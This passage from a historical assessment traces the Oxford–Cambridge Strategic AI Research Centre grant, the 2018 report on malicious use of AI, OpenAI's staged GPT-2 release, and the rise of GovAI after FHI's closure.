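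Forgeries have also been used in elections. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The American communications regulator later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI-generated video in which the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appeared to say on camera something he had only told a news website.

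These cases support the forecast that forgeries would enter politics, but they are much weaker evidence of harm, since neither shows how many voters changed their minds. Brundage and colleagues had written mostly about bots, hostile propaganda and authoritarian states. But the Schumer video came from an ordinary campaign organisation, and whether it counts as malicious is debatable. There is less public evidence about surveillance because governments rarely publish it. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests, apparently for the Chinese authorities.

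The forecasts about physical attacks have come true mostly in war. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers worth far more than the drones. The attack fits the prediction that cheap robots would outmatch expensive defences, but a state carried it out, and people apparently did most of the flying. Terrorist attacks with fully autonomous drones do not seem to have become common, nor do crashes caused by tampering with the signs that driverless cars read.

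### Reactions in 2018

The criticisms made in 2018 were mostly mild. Vice pointed out that AI could beat people at Go but still struggled to tell a turtle from a gun. Brundage had a good answer to this kind of doubt in Cambridge's announcement. He noted that AI can be worse than a person at a task and still be dangerous because it is much easier to scale up. For example, a fraudster who can send many messages does not need all of them to be convincing.

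Ariel Conn, who interviewed Avin for FLI's podcast, found the report "kind of depressing". Avin apologised for the gloom and said that almost all the authors were fairly or very optimistic about AI. He compared the report to a study of electrocution written early in the age of electricity, which would have sounded sad even though the benefits turned out to be far greater. He also pointed out that at least half the report was about reducing the risks. Because electricity does not help criminals choose their victims, the comparison works better for accidents than for misuse.

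Conn also doubted that people would sabotage driverless cars, since anyone can already steal a stop sign and few do. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, the other guest, replied that instructions for fooling AI are easy to find online and that a driver might not notice an altered sign. Avin added that the culprit could be far away by the time of the crash. These are good reasons to expect more sabotage than before, though Conn seems to have been right so far that few people want to do it.

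The definition of malicious use was harder to defend. A few weeks after the report appeared, newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. Avin could not say whether the case met the definition, because the people involved might have wanted to do harm, not cared about it, or thought they were following the normal rules of politics. He agreed that the definition "could be seen as problematic" but called it the best they could do.

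### OpenAI and the decision to hold back GPT-2

The report's best-documented influence is on OpenAI. For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed members of the AI research community about how they share their work. He treats the report as part of the groundwork for OpenAI's decision in February 2019 not to release the full version of its GPT-2 language model. OpenAI gave the risk of malicious use as its reason.

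In between, in April 2018, OpenAI published its charter, in which it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". No other prominent AI laboratory argued this publicly at the time. A member of OpenAI who had helped write the report told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" about rules for publication, and that acting on them is harder.

OpenAI's caution predated the report. Shevlane found that some of the company's staff had already been thinking about the risks of publishing, and Sutskever had emailed Musk about becoming less open a year before the workshop. The AI researcher Ian Goodfellow had also already used the phrase "malicious use of AI" in an online answer in August 2016. Three of the report's authors also worked at OpenAI, so ideas probably travelled in both directions. The report seems to have given people inside the company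 a shared vocabulary and some outside support for a change they were already considering.

Playing with the model probably mattered more. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that staff became alarmed in late 2018 when they saw how well GPT-2 could write false news stories. Colleagues advised against releasing it before the American elections that November. The senior member and another member of the policy team also said that the decision was partly symbolic, meant to show that a laboratory could depart from the usual practice.

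OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, beginning with a version less than a tenth the size of the largest. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) lists others who followed its example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back a large version of a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, a programmer who had reproduced the full GPT-2 by himself, decided not to publish his copy. Crootof could find only three sets of guidelines that openly accepted limited publication: the report on malicious use, OpenAI's charter and a European Union checklist. She had co-written the report, so she was not a neutral judge of its importance.

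Many researchers objected. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and others suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI". Crootof accepted that companies might use safety as a pretext, as the report had warned, but argued that they could still be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding it. Outsiders could then judge whether the reasons were believable.

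It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that the company had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated the model, although nobody had yet released a version as large as the biggest GPT-2. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use by then, and quoted researchers who thought the replications had made the secrecy pointless. Peter Eckersley, another of the report's authors, called the staged release "a useful experiment". OpenAI published the full model in November 2019.

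In 2020, OpenAI chose to let customers use its next model, GPT-3, over the internet instead of downloading it. This was one of the options that Brundage and his colleagues had wanted people to study, and Brundage was working at OpenAI by then. However, Brundage and his colleagues had noted in 2018 that companies already sold image recognition this way, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to charge for access.

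## What grew out of the centre, and how much the grant can claim

The February 2017 workshop on misuse seems to have been the last event that FHI announced under the SAIRC's name. By then Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist, was taking over much of FHI's work on AI strategy. His group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). FLI has described GovAI as the main research programme to have "evolved from this center", but GovAI traces its own history to Yale.

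### From Yale to Oxford

Dafoe and Flynn set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group in 2016. According to Kumar, they planned to study relations between the great powers, the domestic politics of AI and how much different countries were investing in it. This political science research was easier to divide among people than Bostrom's kind of work. One volunteer could look up France's spending on AI while another looked up South Korea's, which may be how 11 researchers kept more than 30 volunteers busy.

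Both Yale and Oxford could claim the group. Dafoe led it from Yale, and GovAI wrote in 2021 that its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, had been a founding member of the Yale research group from which GovAI grew. FHI counted what was apparently the same group among its own projects, since Flynn worked in Oxford.

At the end of 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote that it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top American university. This was almost certainly Dafoe, who took a year's leave from Yale in 2017 to work with FHI. Open Philanthropy, much of whose giving is funded by the foundation Good Ventures, helped to pay for the move. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* lists two gifts to Yale in July 2017, totalling $299,320. They were for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance in Oxford, two full-time research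 assistants, travel and conferences.

By the autumn Dafoe and Flynn were organising an AI strategy team, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) described its members' work. Garfinkel was looking for historical cases that might help with the international governance of AI. Jade Leung, a new doctoral student in international relations, was going to study what global institutions for advanced AI might look like. Baobao Zhang, a doctoral student at Yale who was visiting Oxford, had surveyed the public about regulating AI. An intern, Tamay Besiroglu, was modelling AI races and ways to make them less dangerous. FHI did not describe any of them as SAIRC staff.

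Dafoe and Brundage also wrote FHI's submission to the House of Lords committee on AI. It can reasonably be credited to the SAIRC, since Brundage was the centre's policy fellow, but it was one of more than 200 and its effect is hard to judge. FHI had a clearer success with the House of Commons in 2016, when Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the science and technology committee. The committee cited a written submission from FHI and a partner organisation when it recommended a standing commission on AI, and FHI reported that the government agreed in January 2017 to create one. Cotton-Barratt was not a SAIRC fellow, though, so the best evidence of FHI's influence on Parliament in those years has little to do with the centre.

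### No closing date

Nobody seems to have announced the end of the SAIRC. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still mentioned research on AI policy at the centre in its update for the first three months of 2017, but its next two updates described the work of many of the same people without using the centre's name. FHI stopped using the name in its updates more than a year before FLI's grant period was due to end on 31 August 2018. In 2018, FLI still wrote about the centre as if it were active.

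The SAIRC probably had no separate organisation to close. It had at most two fellows, who worked in the offices of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Leike had left by the end of 2016. In the spring of 2017 FHI was planning to reorganise its research into more separate units, and a unit led by Dafoe would have made the SAIRC name unnecessary for the same work. Sandberg dates the centre's start to 2016, presumably because its fellows arrived then. If so, it was a working group for about one year of the three-year grant.

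GovAI, the centre's successor, now says it was founded at Yale in 2016, but in a 2021 announcement it gave the year as 2018. Sandberg writes that FHI launched the Governance of AI Program in 2017. The dates are consistent if 2016 refers to the Yale group, 2017 to the programme at FHI and 2018 to the year the programme began calling itself a centre. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI said the new name was partly meant to signal growth. It had five full-time researchers and affiliates in Europe and the United States. Dafoe gave a higher count, "almost a dozen of us", in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

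### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe drafted a research agenda in July 2017, during his first months with the team, and published a full version on 27 August 2018, four days before the SAIRC's grant period ended. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) defined the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. AI safety is about how people build the technology, and governance is about the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. For example, a developer needs the right goals and incentives, and enough time and training to act on them.

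This is much broader than Dewey's definition of strategy in 2015, which covered only the risk of losing control. Dafoe listed that risk as one of four sources of catastrophe. Another was a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow because it had reliable lie detectors, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere. AI might also cause a war between great powers, either because one side attacked before a rival could pull ahead or because events moved too fast for people to manage. These are close to the dangers that GiveWell had found neglected in 2015.

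Dafoe's fourth danger, the erosion of values through competition, is less familiar. A country might care about privacy but give some of it up because a rival's mass surveillance was making the rival richer. A few years later it would face the same choice about another value. Each decision could be reasonable, but after enough of them the country would have lost most of what it had wanted to protect.

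He divided the research into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI may be able to do, how fast it is improving and how difficult it is to make safe. AI politics is about how governments, companies and the public pursue their interests, including in a race. AI ideal governance is about what arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate. A treaty to limit the training of very large AI systems would raise questions in every cluster, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, whether the United States and China would each gain by cheating, and who should control the inspectors.

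The question about safety is the most useful link with the SAIRC's earlier papers. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a machine learning conference, Dafoe suggested that safety might add 10% to 1,000% to the cost of developing an advanced system. For a $1 billion system, that is $100 million to $10 billion. A company would gain little by avoiding the smaller cost, but it might feel unable to pay the larger one unless its rivals did too. Dafoe also asked whether developers could prove to others that a system was safe, and whether they could do the safety work alongside the rest or only at the end. Bostrom's argument about openness depends on the assumption that some of this work has to wait until the end, which Dafoe treated as a question for researchers to investigate.

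The agenda is less helpful to anyone, such as a minister, who wants to know what to do first. Dafoe warned readers that it was long and dense and covered subjects outside his expertise. He said he had deliberately not ranked the questions, because researchers should specialise in what suits them. This makes sense in a document meant to attract new people to a field.

Dafoe also relied on uncertain forecasts. He wrote that experts saw about a 10% chance that AI would radically change wealth or power within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. The figures came from a survey he had helped to run, which asked AI researchers when AI would be better than all humans at all tasks. He admitted that these researchers were not known to be good forecasters. But the case for starting work early did not need precise numbers, because even a 10% chance of a change that large would justify more than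 the handful of people then studying it.

Sandberg thinks that with the programme and the agenda, "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". As an insider, he could be expected to say so, but the agenda did describe the field much more fully than the SAIRC's 190-word public summary had. GovAI followed it with research that was narrower and easier to check. Jeffrey Ding used an index he had developed to compare China's AI capabilities with those of other countries. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, which matters for the forecasts in the report on malicious use. For example, if only a few people search a program for flaws, attackers may benefit because most flaws stay unpatched, but if thousands search, defenders may find nearly all of them first.

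### GovAI leaves Oxford, and Oxford closes FHI

GovAI left the university in 2021. According to its announcement, the immediate cause was that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, which Oxford would not let him combine with his post there. Sandberg says GovAI wanted to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. Both explanations are probably true. Dafoe's new job forced a decision, and the faculty had already stopped FHI from hiring or raising money in 2020, so a growing group had little reason to stay.

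GovAI became independent in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and announced its relaunch as a non-profit that October. Dafoe became its president and Garfinkel its acting director. GovAI reported that its new advisory board included Toby Ord of FHI and Helen Toner, a co-author of the report on malicious use. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Garfinkel still runs GovAI, now as executive director (GovAI, *Ben Garfinkel*).

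GovAI's first offices as a non-profit were in the same building as FHI's. It went on to run fellowships as well as publish research, and training new researchers became one of its two main activities. The SAIRC could not provide this training. Flynn had complained in 2017 that organisations in the field lacked the capacity to take in new researchers.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. It had around 40 staff just before the pandemic, but after the freeze of 2020 it could not replace people who left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after the university had approved it. Sandberg tells the story from FHI's side, so the faculty may well have had reasons that he leaves out. But slow administration would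 also have been a serious problem for a three-year centre with fellowships to fill.

Research on the subject continued at Oxford. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a technical programme at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. That was about $5.4 million, more than three times what FLI had awarded Oxford and Cambridge together ten years earlier.

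### The Cambridge successor

The main successor in Cambridge is AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER and CFI run jointly and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. Its researchers study how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects, look for measures that would help in many possible futures, and work with governments and companies to put them into practice. Brundage's 2017 scenario workshop was also meant to find measures that would help in several futures, and the programme's interest in the long term is similar to the SAIRC's.

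Cambridge's later work on AI is harder to trace to FLI's grant than GovAI is. When CFI won its Leverhulme funding, CSER wrote in a news release for FLI that the new centre would work extensively with the SAIRC. They worked together at least once, on the workshop on misuse. But the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million was a much more obvious source of Cambridge's later work than a share of FLI's $1.5 million, and no Cambridge researcher is known to have held an SAIRC post.

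The personal ties between the universities outlasted the centre. In September 2019 Avin led a session at FHI to design *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act out how AI might develop. It was one way to do the policy testing that the applicants had promised FLI in 2015. When the British government published its National AI Strategy in 2021, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh responded jointly for FHI and CSER. They praised the strategy's commitments on AI safety research and on computing power for universities, and asked the government to fund them.

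### Where the people went

Ó hÉigeartaigh has moved least of the people most closely connected with the centre. According to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he led CSER's main research projects until 2020 and was its acting director from 2021 to 2023. Much of his recent work is on cooperation with researchers in China. Avin was still at CSER when he led the session on the game.

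Several others went to AI companies. Dafoe joined DeepMind, where he has led work on safety and governance. Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI, where he helped lead a team on controlling superintelligent systems. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had come second to new products, and joined Anthropic. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that wants outsiders to audit AI companies. As the SAIRC's policy fellow, he had started a paper on safety agreements that outsiders could verify, so he has been working on the same problem for almost a decade.

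Flynn worked at a think tank at Georgetown University and ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, but lost the Democratic primary. Of the 2017 recruits, Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Besiroglu co-founded the research group Epoch AI.

Bostrom had promised FLI policies for governments and industry leaders. His centre and its successor may have influenced governments and companies more through the people who left to work there than through their publications. That influence is hard to credit to the grant. Leike had already done a doctorate's worth of research when FHI hired him, and DeepMind might have recruited him anyway. The case is a little stronger for Brundage, who was still a doctoral student and had two years at FHI to work on AI policy before OpenAI hired him.

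### Did GovAI evolve from the centre?

The strongest support for FLI's claim comes from 2016, before Dafoe moved to Oxford. FHI hired Brundage with the SAIRC's money and may have used some of it to hire Flynn. Flynn and Dafoe started their group, which FLI lists among the centre's projects, and wrote their paper with Bostrom on the aims of AI policy. FHI also began to plan the workshop on misuse. Bostrom directed the SAIRC and later led the Governance of AI Program with Dafoe. In his research agenda, Dafoe thanked Bostrom, Brundage, Flynn, Leike and Ord, a list that includes both of the SAIRC's known fellows. So the programme took over the centre's subject, its director and several of its people.

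Even if GovAI grew out of the SAIRC, it grew out of the Oxford half. Among the many people Dafoe thanked, only Tallinn had an obvious connection with CSER, at Cambridge, at the time.

The funding records suggest otherwise. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of £1,620,452 in March 2017. FHI planned to add £1 million of this to its reserves, which stood at £327,000, and spend the rest on junior staff. Open Philanthropy later wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* that its earlier support "helped fund part of the Governance of AI program". A third Open Philanthropy record covers a further gift for Dafoe's research after he left Yale. FLI itself made a second award, to Dafoe at Yale, which is listed in its *Governance of AI Programme* (2023).

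| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | FLI | $1.5 million | The SAIRC, at both universities |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $2.0 million | FHI's reserves and new staff |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $299,320 | Dafoe's research and his move to Oxford |
| By the end of 2018 | FLI | $276,000 | Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme |
| After Dafoe left Yale | Open Philanthropy | $429,770 | Dafoe's research at FHI |
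| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4 million | FHI, including GovAI |

The three awards made specifically for Dafoe's work come to about $1 million, two-thirds as much as the SAIRC's whole grant. Zhang and GovAI worked together on a $250,000 grant from another fund, and GovAI thanked the Leverhulme Trust for its support. Sandberg writes that much of the largest award remained unspent after the hiring freeze, so FHI did not get its full benefit. Even so, Open Philanthropy was clearly the more important funder of AI governance at Oxford from 2017.

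Open Philanthropy's money for FHI's reserves may have made FLI's grant more useful. FLI's yearly renewals made it difficult for FHI to promise to keep people on between grants, and Open Philanthropy expected that having more than a year's spending in reserve would let FHI do so.

"Evolved" is therefore a fair description of what happened inside FHI, but it does not show that GovAI needed the SAIRC to exist. Dafoe had his own group and university, and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for his work, so he might have built much the same organisation at Yale. FLI's money probably made Oxford a better place for him to go, because Brundage was already there and Flynn could help him organise a team.

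GovAI's preference for tracing its origins to Yale is also reasonable, though convenient for an organisation that left Oxford on difficult terms. In its 2018 report, when it was still part of FHI, GovAI thanked FLI among its funders but did not say which of FLI's two grants it meant.

### One paper, several claimants

The paper on safe interruption shows why credit for research is difficult to assign. FLI lists it among the SAIRC's three publications. In its 2016 review, FHI listed Armstrong as a fellow of the Alexander Tamas Initiative, an AI safety programme named after a private donor, and described the paper as a collaboration with DeepMind, which employed the other author. FLI therefore credits the SAIRC with a paper whose authors were paid by the Tamas programme and DeepMind.

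Armstrong would probably have written the paper on interruptions without the grant. He had published a technical report in 2010 on making an AI system indifferent to certain events, and he co-wrote a paper on correctable AI systems in 2015. Sandberg includes both in the same line of research. The centre may have helped with travel or publicity, but it is hard to see what else it could have added.

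Acknowledgements give some evidence of who funded some of the other papers. The corrected version of Bostrom's paper on openness acknowledges the European Research Council, while the report on malicious use and the later version of the paper on policy aims acknowledge FLI. Of the strategy publications, the latter two have the strongest evidence of FLI funding, but FLI did not include them among the centre's publications in 2016 because they were unfinished. Even so, an acknowledgement is weak evidence, because researchers often thank every funder who supported any of the authors and don't say how much each one paid.

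In its 2018 report, GovAI also claimed both of these publications, listing the paper on policy aims among its own results and describing the report on malicious use as "incubated and largely prepared by GovAI/FHI". That description is unfair to Cambridge, since Avin led the work jointly with Brundage and CSER helped to organise the workshop. Both projects also began before FHI launched the Governance of AI Program. Adding up the achievements of the SAIRC, FHI and GovAI would therefore count the same work two or three times.

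GovAI's list also includes the survey of AI researchers that Dafoe had used in his agenda. Katja Grace led the survey, and her organisation, AI Impacts, had won a small award in the same FLI competition as the SAIRC. FLI therefore influenced the field through at least one smaller grant as well as its largest.

### What outsiders made of the work

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for supporting FHI in 2017, a year and a half into the SAIRC's grant. It knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions raised by advanced AI. It thought Bostrom an unusually original thinker and valued FHI's collaboration with DeepMind. But it was concerned that FHI's junior researchers worked without much guidance from senior ones and that its technical knowledge of machine learning was somewhat limited. It also thought FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and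 advocacy, even though FHI had won FLI's largest grant to work on policy.

The most important criticism was that each extra pound given to FHI might achieve much less than the one before. Open Philanthropy thought that Bostrom was responsible for a large part of FHI's most influential work, and he already had funding and gave junior staff fairly little guidance. Bostrom also wrote the SAIRC's first strategy paper and co-wrote its paper on policy aims. If he would have written them anyway, FLI's money made a difference mainly through other people's work, such as Brundage's research and the workshop on misuse.

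Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had worked at FHI, and FHI's staff read the text before publication. These ties make the text's criticisms more believable than its praise.

A private donor who compared AI safety organisations at the end of 2016 weighed each group's papers against its budget, and asked whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written them anyway. FHI had spent about £1.1 million that year. The donor ranked the work on safe interruption among the year's most valuable, although it seemed to cover only interruptions during training. The donor also rated Bostrom's paper on openness highly, because nobody else was likely to have written it, but found much of it obvious once stated and suspected that people who wanted to found open AI laboratories would ignore it.

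The record at Cambridge was weaker. In December 2016 CSER had no published research on its website, though it told the donor that several papers were under review. The donor gave CSER considerable credit for CFI but wondered whether a second centre in the same city would have the same trouble finding staff. A year later CSER had begun to list its publications. Two papers on decision theory by Yang Liu, its one specialist in AI, did not mention CSER, so even a small output was hard to attribute to the right institution.

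Unfortunately, FHI asked to be left out of the donor's comparison for 2017, the year the SAIRC's work turned into GovAI's. The donor's method would probably have missed the change anyway. The donor gave almost no credit for workshops, reasonably assuming that a good workshop would eventually lead to papers. The SAIRC's workshop on misuse did lead to one, but not until February 2018, so a review of publications from 2017 or earlier would have missed it.

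The donor also doubted that policy work was useful before leading AI researchers agreed on the dangers, and thought that pressing governments for rules might turn those researchers against safety. People who share that view will see little value in the centre's main purpose, however good its papers were. The report on malicious use is some evidence against that view, since researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind came to Oxford to discuss policy and several of them signed the report. But it recommended no specific government rules, so it doesn't show how the researchers would have reacted to them.
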